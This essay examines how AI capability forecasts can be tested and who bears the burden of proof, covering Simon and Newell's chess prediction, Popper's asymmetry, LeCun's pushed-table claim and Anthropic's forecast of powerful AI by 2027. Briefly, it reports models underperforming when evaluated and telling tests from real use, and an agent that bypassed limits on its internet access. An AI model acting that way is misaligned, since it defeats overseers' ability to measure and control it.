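# Burden of proof and refutation in AI capability forecasts

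## Kinds of forecast and what would refute each

A capability forecast is a claim about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will or will not be able to do, usually by a stated time. Researchers have made such claims since the 1950s, sceptics have responded with forecasts about what machines will never do, and both kinds are sometimes wrong. Refuting a forecast means testing it on its own terms and finding it false, and whether anyone can do that depends a good deal on its wording. A forecast is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false, so even a true forecast can be falsifiable. Some forecasts are worded so that no observation could count against them.

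One of the oldest examples comes from the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. In 1957 Simon delivered a lecture they had written together, which the journal *Operations Research* printed early the next year. The blog Conversable Economist, in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), reprints the lecture's four predictions for the following ten years: a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition"; a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would be framed in terms of computer programs. No machine was chess champion when the decade ended in 1967 (or 1968, counting from print). IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, about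 thirty years after the deadline.

### What a miss counts against

The chess forecast was false because the ten-year limit was part of the claim and the win did not come until 1997. Saying that Simon and Newell "were right in the end" replaces their forecast with a weaker one that has no deadline.

It is harder to tell whether the missed forecast also counts against Simon and Newell's theory. They believed that computers could solve problems heuristically, using the kind of rules of thumb people use, where no guaranteed procedure was available. With Cliff Shaw they wrote a chess program that aimed to imitate human grandmasters and, according to Dr. Dobb's, took more than an hour per move. But the theory alone gives no date. To predict success within ten years, Simon also had to assume a rate of progress, which he said he based partly on the speed of research at the time. The miss shows only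 that the theory, the assumed rate, or both were wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts how the philosopher Imre Lakatos made this point with the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers had used Newton's physics to calculate where an unseen planet must be, and Johann Galle found it there. Lakatos argued that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers would have kept Newton's physics and blamed the atmosphere, or a belt of asteroids hiding the planet. Simon could likewise blame the pace of research and keep the heuristics.

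Deep Blue's win in 1997 also lends little or no support to his theory, because a machine can win at chess without playing the way people do. Conversable Economist notes that Deep Blue won with vastly more powerful computers than anyone had in 1957. *ComputerChess History*, written shortly before Kasparov's defeat, predicted that the victory would come from fast hardware combined with sophisticated software, and attributed the early optimism to a gross underestimate of how complex human thought is.

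A missed forecast can also be held against the forecaster. In 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist, emailed Simon to ask for the source of the chess prediction. Simon's reply, in Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and added that in the equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons. This is hard to defend as a verdict on the chess forecast, but it is at least arguable as a verdict on his judgement, because he was speaking of all four predictions and the reasons for them, and one miss is weak evidence about any forecaster. Conversable Economist suggests more broadly that the people with the most imagination and expertise may be so excited by advances that they understate the difficulties. The same post concedes that overoptimism in 1957 does not prove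 today's optimism unfounded. The miss came from two men in one lecture, and a conclusion about AI forecasters in general would need a sample of them.

### Popper's asymmetry

The standard account of refutation is Karl Popper's, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959 in English). Popper thought the difficulties of inductive logic were insurmountable, meaning that no number of observations can prove a general law. But a single counterexample can refute one, as a black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. This is because "All As are X" means the same as "No A is not-X", so every universal law prohibits something. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the law of the conservation of energy can be restated as the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine.

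Claims of existence work the other way round. One unicorn would establish that unicorns exist, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out that failing to find one in one place does not establish that there are none in another, and no finite search covers everywhere. The encyclopedia entry *Popper, Karl Raimund (1902–1994)* therefore says that a claim of the form "There is (somewhere at some time) an X" is not empirical by Popper's criterion. Specifying a place and a time makes such a claim refutable. Anyone can refute "there is a unicorn in this stable today" by looking in the stable. A deadline makes a forecast refutable in the same way.

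Popper acknowledged that refutation is less clean in practice than in logic. Someone has to decide whether the supposed black swan is a swan and whether it is black. Measurement error and bias can produce a false counterexample, so the research community has to agree to accept the observation. Popper compared that agreement to a jury's verdict, which is reached by rules and open to appeal. In this sense, a company's video of a system doing something is testimony. Popper also insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". Forecasters usually call these resolution criteria, the written rules for judging the forecast.

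### Five forms of forecast

The first kind is the dated forecast, such as "by the end of 2027 some system does X". One system that does X by then proves the forecast true. If the date passes and a proper search finds no such system, the forecast is refuted. The search is finite, but it has to be thorough because a laboratory may have a system that it has shown to nobody.

A forecast without a date can be confirmed by observation but not refuted by it. "AGI will be built" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work) is one of Popper's bare existence claims, but about the future. Simon and Newell also made an undated forecast when they said that "in a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be the same as the range to which people had applied their minds. Failure by any given year doesn't refute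 such a claim, because it could still come true later. Long failure may make it less probable. An argument from an accepted law might also show that what was forecast is impossible, as the conservation of energy does for perpetual motion, but that argument depends on the law being right.

A negative forecast, such as "no language model will ever do X", is a universal law in Popper's sense. A single model that does X would refute it, but no number of failures can prove it. The sceptic who says "never" therefore takes a bigger logical risk than the enthusiast who says "some day", although people often treat the sceptic's position as the cautious one. Sceptics can fix this by adding a date. "No system will do X before 2030" is the exact denial of the forecast that some system will, and we will know by 2030 which is right.

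Some forecasts project a trend, such as growth in AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Suppose the best horizon today is one hour and a forecaster says it will double every six months. After two years, it should have doubled four times, to 16 hours. If evaluators then measure 8 hours, it has doubled only three times, or once every eight months. This result refutes the forecast if the forecaster said that measurements would stay within, for example, a quarter of the projected value. If the forecaster named no margin, a critic will call the result a failure, a supporter will call it a temporary slowdown, and they will have no way to settle the disagreement.

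Popper complained that people mistake trends for laws. A law holds everywhere, while a trend, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, is a particular fact about a stretch of history and may change or reverse when the conditions behind it do. Good data can therefore establish a trend up to today without proving that it will continue next year. Anyone who projects the trend forward assumes that whatever drove it, such as money, chips or new methods, will persist.

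Writing the assumption down turns the claim into a conditional forecast, such as "if a developer trains a model with ten times the computing power, it will do X". This forecast is refuted only if a developer trains such a model and it doesn't do X. If nobody trains one, the forecast remains untested. Popper considered conditional predictions the normal kind in science. Science can also make unconditional predictions, such as when an eclipse will occur, but only by combining conditional predictions with the knowledge that their conditions hold. This works for eclipses because the solar system, unlike society, is isolated and repeats itself. Popper added that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. By that standard, a forecast of what researchers will have invented by 2027 is prophecy rather than scientific prediction.

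This is a fair warning about how confident forecasters should be, but it doesn't affect whether their forecasts can be refuted. Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast was not based on a law of nature, yet it could still be checked when the ten years ended in 1967.

| Form | Example | What would refute it | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated | "By the end of 2027 some system does X" | The date passes and an adequate search finds no such system | One system that does X in time |
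| Undated | "AGI will be built" | No observation; at most an argument from an accepted law | One such system |
| Negative | "No language model will ever do X" | One language model that does X | No observation; at most an argument from an accepted law |
| Trend | "The horizon doubles every six months until 2028" | Readings outside the stated margin | Readings inside the margin up to the end date, and no further |
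| Conditional | "If a developer trains a model ten times larger, it will do X" | The condition comes about and X does not | The condition comes about and so does X |

Forecasts often combine these forms. The chess prediction, for example, had both a date and a condition. Forecasts that state a probability, such as 70 per cent by 2030, need separate treatment because a single miss does not refute them.

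### The pushed table

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a clear example of a negative forecast in a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He argued that text holds only a tiny part of the information about the world that an intelligent machine would need, and that machines should learn from something richer, such as video. His example was that everybody knows an object on a table will move with the table when it is pushed. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," LeCun said. He predicted that a machine trained on text, however powerful ("your GPT 5000 or whatever it is"), was "never gonna learn about this".

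These are two universal negatives, one about texts and one about machines. The claim about texts is false, and no AI is needed to refute it, because school physics problems about a block resting on a moving cart explain the matter, including friction. LeCun derived his claim about machines from his claim about texts, so his stated reason for it fails. The claim about machines could still be true for some other reason.

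A single model trained only on text would refute this forecast if it had learned what happens to the object. The closest evidence comes from a related dispute. In January 2020 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, published a set of easy questions that GPT-2 got wrong, including one about counting trophies on a table. Scott Alexander bet in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that larger models would overcome such failures. The forum post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* later reported that GPT-4 had answered every question in Alexander's post correctly. This result is slightly less sweeping than it sounds, because the tester first gave GPT-4 a short description of the task and Alexander had reproduced most but not all of Marcus's questions.

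Freethink offers evidence for the other side, from the period of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Language models often failed questions such as how many vegetables remain on a plate after someone puts a tomato and a carrot on it, turns it upside down, and turns it back. These failures show that the models were unreliable, but they give little support to a forecast of "never", which a single success would refute, and models have improved since. None of the tests in this section used LeCun's table example, but they make it very likely that his forecast, as he worded it, is false.

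The proper test is now difficult to run for two reasons. LeCun was speaking of machines trained purely on text, and many current models also learn from images, so their success would not be a counterexample. The interview transcript also gives the answer, and a later model may have been trained on it. New variants, such as a cup on a tray or a book in a drawer that someone pulls open, would be a better test.

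LeCun has kept the theory, but his examples have moved towards physical skill. In a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann Lecun*, he pointed out that machines cannot learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher as any ten-year-old can. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes him saying that researchers cannot yet reproduce the intelligence of a cat or a rat. PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence* reports that he said at the CES trade show that large language models cannot reach AGI, which he prefers to call "human-level intelligence". A chatbot's right answer about a pushed table refutes none of these claims. LeCun is in much the same position as Simon in 1998. He chose a poor example, but its failure was never enough to refute the theory.

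### Five verdicts

A forecast is *met* when what it describes comes about on its stated terms. *ComputerChess History* said of the contest with Kasparov that "inevitably the humans must concede", without giving a date, and Deep Blue's win met that forecast.

A forecast is *refuted* when someone has tested it on its own terms and found it false, as with Simon and Newell's ten years.

A forecast is *open* when nobody has yet been able to test it because the date, the condition or the means of measurement is still missing. LeCun's claim that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence is open because the two sides have not agreed on how to measure such intelligence.

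A forecast is *void* when the condition attached to it is not met, so it is never tested. If a rule had barred machines from championship chess through 1967, the chess forecast would have been void.

A forecast is *unresolvable* when its date has passed but the wording or the measurements allow no verdict. Simon and Newell's forecast about music is unresolvable because they did not say which critics had to accept the music, or how many. In the same lecture, Simon mentioned that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that "a competent judge" had told him the result was aesthetically interesting. If one judge was enough, the forecast was already nearly fulfilled when he made it.

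## Who has to show what in an argument about a forecast

When a forecaster and a critic disagree about what AI will be able to do, each tends to demand proof from the other. The burden of proof is the duty to support a claim. A party that fails to meet this burden loses the argument, even if the other side has shown nothing. Who bears the burden therefore matters most when evidence is thin, as it usually is with forecasts about technology.

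### Presumption

Richard Whately, an English logician and clergyman, gave the classic account of the burden of proof in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). He wrote that a position with a presumption in its favour "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it", and that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to overturn it. The presumption doesn't mean the position is probable, just as a court presumes a defendant innocent however many defendants turn out to be guilty. Whately also held that existing institutions, including the Church, have a presumption in their favour, so anyone who proposes a change has to give a reason for it.

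Whately's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever predicts a change, but in an argument about AI, the sceptic and the forecaster can each claim to be predicting none. Suppose AI systems' time horizon has been doubling every six months. The sceptic can say that no system today does a month's work unaided, so anyone who expects one has to explain why. The forecaster can reply that the doubling is the existing state of affairs, and that the sceptic has to explain why it would stop. Both descriptions are accurate, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. The two would do better to look at what drives the trend, and at how probable they thought each outcome beforehand (their priors).

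Courts have fixed rules about who must prove what. In *Burden of Proof* (1988), the philosopher Douglas Walton gives the example of the presumption that someone who has been missing without explanation for more than seven years is dead. It holds until there is evidence that the person is alive, and it helps families who could never prove the death directly. The philosopher Petar Bodlović has questioned whether presumptions, as Walton describes them, shift the burden of proof. AI forecasts have no comparable rule, so anyone who claims that the presumption favors their side has to argue for that too.

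### How the burden moves between the parties

Walton treats an argument as a dialogue in which each party builds up commitments, the propositions it has asserted or conceded. When one party asserts something, the other may ask for support. Lawyers have a maxim for this, "He who asserts must prove." The burden on a party's main claim stays in place throughout, while smaller burdens pass back and forth as each side makes new assertions.

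A critic's burden of proof depends on what he asserts. In what Walton calls a dispute, one party's thesis negates the other's, and both have to prove something. In a weaker kind of disagreement, one party defends a thesis and the other merely doubts it, so only the first has a burden of proof. A critic who says "I'm not convinced that AI will do this by 2030" is expressing doubt, but one who says "AI will not do this by 2030" is making a forecast and has to give reasons for it, just as the optimist does.

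People can avoid having to defend a claim by phrasing it as a question. *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (2002) gives an example in which one person says a train leaves at ten and another replies that, as far as he knows, it goes every odd hour. Each has taken a standpoint and has to defend it. But when the second person asks "Is that so?", the first answers "Yes, isn't it?", which leaves the second to do the arguing. "Language models have stopped improving, haven't they?" shifts the burden in the same way. The honest reply is to ask why the speaker thinks so.

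Whately thought people too often miss the chance to give that reply. He compared them to soldiers who leave a fort they could easily hold and are defeated in the open field. Walton's example is a member of parliament who asks why his constituents are suffering "savage and unacceptable" cutbacks. A minister who answers that the government is doing its best has conceded that the cutbacks are savage. Similarly, a forecaster who is asked why her forecast failed and starts explaining the delay has conceded the failure before anyone has established it. Insisting that the other side prove its claim first is a good way to win arguments, but two people who both do only that won't learn much from each other.

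### Producing evidence and persuading

Lawyers split the burden of proof into two duties, which Walton also treats separately in *Burden of Proof, Presumption and Argumentation*. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the court to consider an issue. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury. In many jurisdictions, for example, a defendant who pleads self-defence has to produce some evidence of it, such as a witness who saw the other man draw a knife. The prosecution then has to persuade the jury that it was not self-defence.

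Courts also vary how strong the proof has to be. Walton lists three standards. The lowest, a preponderance of the evidence, requires that the claim be more likely true than not. The next is clear and convincing evidence, and the highest, used for criminal guilt, is proof beyond reasonable doubt. The criminal standard is so high because courts reconstruct past events from uncertain evidence and will sometimes get them wrong, and the law treats convicting an innocent person as worse than letting a guilty one go.

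People arguing about AI often confuse these duties. A forecaster who wants others to take a possibility seriously only has to produce evidence for it. If she has a measured trend and an explanation of what drives it, objecting that she hasn't proved it will happen doesn't refute her, because she didn't claim to have proved it. If she wants a government to plan on the assumption that it will happen, she has to persuade the government, and the same trend may not be enough.

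Even a persuasive argument can leave its conclusion improbable. Walton describes a Canadian television programme, *The Great Debate*, whose audience voted before and after each debate. The side that gained votes won. Suppose a forecaster raises her listeners' probability for a forecast from 5 per cent to 25 per cent. She has won by the programme's rule, but her listeners still think the forecast is probably wrong.

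### What the forecaster and the critic owe

A forecaster must give a testable claim, so that critics can check it when the date arrives, and reasons for it, so that they can assess it before then. Simon supported his chess forecast by appealing to the speed of research at the time. This turned out to be a bad reason, but a critic in 1957 could have examined it. If a forecaster gives no reasons, her audience may ignore her, but they should not call the forecast false on that ground, because many guesses come true by luck.

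A critic who says AI will never do something must also give reasons. LeCun accepted this duty when he gave a reason for his forecast about machines trained on text. That reason failed, which left the forecast unsupported but did not show that it was false.

A critic who says a forecast has been "refuted" is making a claim about the past, and has to show that somebody tested the forecast and that it failed. The critic has to quote the forecast as it was worded, then show that its date has passed, that any condition attached to it was met, that the test could have detected success, and what the result was. This was easy for the chess forecast, because it is well known who held the title in 1967. It would be much harder for a forecast that "by the end of 2027 some AI system will do a month of a programmer's work unaided", because many systems might qualify and trying two of them would not be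 enough to test it.

It would be unfair to make the critic examine every computer in the world to show that a forecast failed. The forecaster needs only one system that does what she predicted, and if one exists, she can probably find it more easily than he can rule it out. So once the deadline has passed and a reasonable search has found nothing, it is fair to ask her to name the system. If she says that a company has it but is keeping it secret, that is a new claim, and she has to support it. Courts treat an insanity plea in much the same way. The prosecution has to prove the crime, but a defendant who says he was insane at the time has to prove that.

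Anyone who says a forecast has come true has the same duties. A company that demonstrates a system once, on a task it chose, has produced evidence, but whether it has met the burden of persuasion depends on what was predicted and whether others can repeat the result.

### Arguing from ignorance

Both sides are sometimes tempted to treat the other's lack of proof as proof of their own view. Logicians call this mistake the argument from ignorance, and it covers both "nobody has shown that AI will do this, so it won't" and "nobody has shown that AI can't do this, so it will." Walton analyzes it as a move from not accepting a proposition to accepting its opposite. But a person can be unconvinced both that AI will write a prize-winning novel by 2030 and that it won't.

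A less obvious version of the error is to treat a forecast as established because nobody has disproved it. Nobody can disprove "some system will do X by 2035" before that date, so the lack of a disproof so far is no evidence for it. A sceptic's claim that no machine will ever do X also can't be disproved until a machine does X, and the lack of a counterexample supports that claim only if people have seriously tried to get machines to do X.

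But an absence of evidence can sometimes support a conclusion. Suppose, Walton writes, that a thorough FBI investigation finds no evidence that a man called Bob is a Soviet spy. The investigators can reasonably conclude, at least provisionally, that he isn't one. Walton adds that this may not be an argument from ignorance, because the investigators have learned something about Bob. They would have learned much less from a cursory search.

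How strongly a failed search for an ability counts as evidence that the ability is absent depends on how likely the search was to find it if it was there. Suppose a test detects a certain ability nine times out of ten in systems that have it, and never in systems that lack it. A negative result is then certain if the ability is absent and has a 10 per cent chance if it is present, so it is ten times as probable in the first case (a likelihood ratio of ten). If the test detects the ability only two times out of ten, the ratio is 1 to 0.8, or 1.25, and a negative result is very weak evidence of absence.

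With AI systems, it is difficult to know which kind of test one has. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review the problem in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Experiments have found models that perform worse under evaluation than elsewhere, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Developers also use red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that a risk isn't necessarily low because a red team didn't find it, particularly if the team had limited access or resources. An optimist could use the same point to defend a forecast that seems to have missed.

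Tests can also err in the optimist's favour by overstating what a model can do. Many benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, have multiple-choice questions that a model can sometimes answer by a shortcut. A critic who discounts a high score for this reason should accept that a low score may also be wrong, and should explain in each case why he thinks so.

### Evidence inside AI companies

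A search that covers only public systems may miss the best ones. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones. The companies also know how their models did in internal evaluations and what safety problems arose in development, and they keep much of this private. Independent researchers can't easily repeat the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

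There is a good argument that a company in this position should produce its evidence. It can easily open its records, which outsiders can't otherwise see. If outsiders had to disprove whatever it said, it could make claims nobody could challenge. Walton describes a customer who sued a dry cleaner over a lost dress but had also lost her receipt. The cleaner produced its books, which contained no record of the dress, and the judge ruled against her because she had the burden of proof. But if the cleaner had only said that its books contained no record, nobody could have checked.

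Whether a company has the burden of proof depends on whether it has made a claim. If it announces that an internal system can do a month of a programmer's work, it must provide evidence for that. If an independent forecaster says that some company will have such a system by 2027, the companies have made no claim and have no burden of proof. They may still have a duty to disclose because the public could be at risk, but that duty would apply even if nobody had made a forecast.

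Companies can reply that they have good reasons for secrecy. Bengio and colleagues accept that a company may keep its training data private to protect intellectual property, competitive advantage or the security of its models, but note that secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. The case for secrecy is even stronger for some evaluations, because publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might help someone make one.

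These are good reasons to limit who sees the evidence, but not to believe a claim without it. A company can let outside evaluators run their own tests under a confidentiality agreement and publish their conclusion without the dangerous details. The evaluators must be free to publish an unwelcome result, and a summary written by the company is not a substitute for their tests. If a company refuses even this, the public should treat its claim as unsupported, though not necessarily false.

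A company's silence is weak evidence that it has no impressive system to announce. Companies usually want customers and investors to hear about such systems, but a company may keep quiet about one because it is worried about competitors or still testing for safety. Silence alone doesn't justify a critic in calling a forecast refuted, or a forecaster in claiming that the company must have the system by now.

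### The cost of being wrong

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence alone cannot determine how much proof is enough. No evidence ever proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought that decision should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. We need to be more certain that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

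Statisticians make such choices routinely. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level will wrongly report an effect in one out of twenty cases where there is none. She could choose 1 per cent instead, and the data don't determine which level is right. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that setting off the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

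An obvious objection is that scientists should state the probability and let others decide what to do about it, as many AI forecasters do. Rudner replied that anyone who states that the probability is, say, 10 per cent has accepted a hypothesis about the probability, and so had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. This is true but proves less than he wanted, because a forecaster can be careful about a rough figure without deciding how society should treat a 10 per cent chance.

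Other critics separated belief from action. Wavell argued that Rudner had shown that ethics affects whether we accept hypotheses for social or medical purposes, but had not shown this for science that aims purely at knowledge. *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi, 1982) examines in detail a well-known critique by the philosopher Isaac Levi. There is a strong case for separating belief from action, at least with forecasts. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £20 million if a forecast comes true. If the forecast has probability *p*, the precaution saves £20 million × *p* on average, so it is worth buying whenever *p* is above 5 per cent. If it cost £12 million, *p* would have to be above 60 per cent. A government that thinks the forecast has a 10 per cent chance should therefore buy the cheap precaution and refuse the expensive one, even though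 its belief about the forecast is the same in both cases.

The separation also stops a forecaster from making her claim easier to accept by making it more frightening, as she could if serious consequences lowered the standard for *believing* it. A terrible outcome is worth investigating, but it isn't more likely because it would be terrible. Heather Douglas, who agrees with Rudner that values belong in science, traces the debate to philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s (Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*). In her view, values may help to settle how much evidence we should ask for, but may not take the place of evidence.

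A forecaster who advises a government can't fully separate estimating probabilities from making value judgments. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that the critics were right about Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. An adviser has to choose between writing "unlikely" and "we cannot rule it out". Both phrases may fit a 10 per cent chance, but a minister will probably react to them quite differently.

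Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI systems change quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly. If policy makers act early, they may entrench measures that are useless or harmful. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend particular policies, but their description makes it hard to defend a blanket rule that whoever wants action must prove the danger first, because waiting can also cause harm. A blanket rule that developers must prove their systems safe would ask too much of developers, since computer scientists cannot yet give strong, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harm. It makes more sense to ask for stronger evidence when a measure is costly or hard to reverse.

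In 2025, several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards without proof of danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Walton gives an example that supports this reasoning, even though it looks like an argument from ignorance. A man who doesn't know whether a gun is loaded is right to handle it as if it were, but he would be wrong to tell people afterwards that it had been loaded. Similarly, the extra safeguards are not evidence that the models could have helped anyone build a weapon. If it turns out that the models couldn't have helped, no forecast will have failed, because the companies never said that they could.

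## Forecasts that cannot yet be tested

A falsifiable forecast can remain untested for four reasons. Its date may not have arrived, or the condition attached to it may not have been met. Evaluators may have no way to measure the result. The forecaster and her critics may also expect the same events until very late, so that earlier evidence favours neither. Waiting is enough to settle a forecast whose only problem is its date, but not one that nobody knows how to measure.

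### The date has not come

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations on AI policy. In the announcement, it wrote that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. The term comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do through a computer. It would work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

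Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to make this checkable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which he wrote in late 2025. He inferred that powerful AI should pass three tests:

- It can do all or virtually all AI research and development (R&D) without human help, at least about as fast as people would.
- In most scientific fields, it can take over virtually all the R&D that a given company or laboratory does remotely.
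- It can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt generously reads "early 2027" as the first half of the year. He would call the forecast clearly falsified if AI systems obviously could not do any of these things by the start of July 2027. A system that automated AI R&D but couldn't do most office jobs would fall short of Amodei's description, but by Greenblatt's rule the forecast would not be clearly falsified. He treats the automation of AI R&D as the minimum, which is sensible because Anthropic's staff would almost certainly know whether it had happened, though outsiders might find out later.

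It is also unclear how confident Anthropic was. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50 per cent, but Anthropic said in its formal submission only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and Amodei wrote in his essay that it might take much longer. Greenblatt, whose own estimate was 6 per cent, supposed that Anthropic meant about 50 per cent. If so, a miss would be weaker evidence against its judgement than if it had claimed to be sure.

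July 2027 is late to learn that the forecast was right, so Greenblatt asked what people should expect to see in 2026 if it was. He assumed that a developer would finish training powerful AI at the start of March 2027, and worked backwards using the order of events in AI 2027, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. The scenario takes 27 months to get from the stage he thought AI had roughly reached to powerful AI. He had only 17 months, from October 2025 to March 2027, so he shortened each stage to about 60 per cent of its length. For example, an AI that can replace the best programmers comes six months before powerful AI in the scenario and about three and a half months before it in his timeline.

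| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day's work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks' work |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months' work |
| December 2026 | AI can replace them | All or virtually all |

AI has fallen behind this timeline on the length of tasks it can finish. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) made the measurements on its own set of tasks. Greenblatt thought that engineering work inside AI companies was harder than these tasks, so he halved METR's figures. That reduces a 40-hour week to 20 hours, or two and a half working days, which is past the March milestone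 but well short of the one for June.

Even 20 hours may be too high. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend would suggest. He had little or no such data from Anthropic, whose unreleased models might do better.

Anthropic may be ahead of the timeline on speed. METR's researchers examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its estimate from benchmark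 scores was 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

These figures allow a rough check on the September milestone. If AI caused 80 per cent of an increase of 0.9, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt had estimated that making engineers ten times faster would speed up AI progress by only about 70 per cent. By his conversion, Anthropic's engineers could already be working ten times faster, twice the speed-up he had tentatively forecast for September.

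Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who used the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered the informal polls with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey's small sample and question framing in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. The calculation from Greenblatt's conversion isn't much stronger evidence, since AI may have sped up work other than engineering.

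The December milestone looks out of reach. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, and so far less through fully autonomous work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He neither repeated nor withdrew the forecast for 2027 in his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

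Parts of Amodei's description may come true well before the rest. It includes proving unsolved theorems, and thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If the proof stands, nobody could reasonably deny that this part has come true. But the description also includes writing extremely good novels, and the same post calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

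Greenblatt derived the milestone of AI being able to replace research engineers by the end of December from Anthropic's forecast, which never said this would happen by then. He added his own assumptions, chiefly that progress would be fairly smooth and would follow the order of events in AI 2027. As with Simon's ten years, a miss would show only that the forecast or at least one of the added assumptions is wrong. Anthropic could answer that it had expected a breakthrough in early 2027.

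But Anthropic would then need to give a reason for expecting a breakthrough. Greenblatt estimated that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend happen closer to once a decade than once every couple of years. The date of the missed milestone matters too. Missing the March 2026 milestone left a year in which progress could take some other path, so it was mostly evidence against the derivation. Missing the December milestone would leave about three months for AI to replace the engineers, then the researchers, and then most other people who work at a computer. That would be strong evidence against the forecast on almost any path, though the forecast would not be settled until its date.

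Anthropic could have avoided the ambiguity by publishing its own milestones. Greenblatt asked for them and knew of only one set, Amodei's forecast of how much code AI would soon be writing. If that forecast proved wrong, it would count directly against Amodei, because he made it himself.

The same rules apply to Greenblatt, who expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March milestone, with AI completing tasks that take nearly a day and engineers working about 1.75 times as fast. Judging by the evidence so far, he was too cautious. He had said in advance that if progress fell between his forecast and the derived timeline, he would expect powerful AI sooner than before and Anthropic should expect it later.

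### The condition has not been met

METR's findings about Anthropic led other forecasters to bring their dates forward. thezvi quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, whose forecasters now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that can take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously put his median date at about 2030. Their expectation will have failed if 2027 ends without such a system, unless governments or companies have deliberately slowed development substantially, in which case the forecast would not apply.

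It is hard to say what counts as substantial. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September that it was pausing training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access. Amodei called that month for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not.

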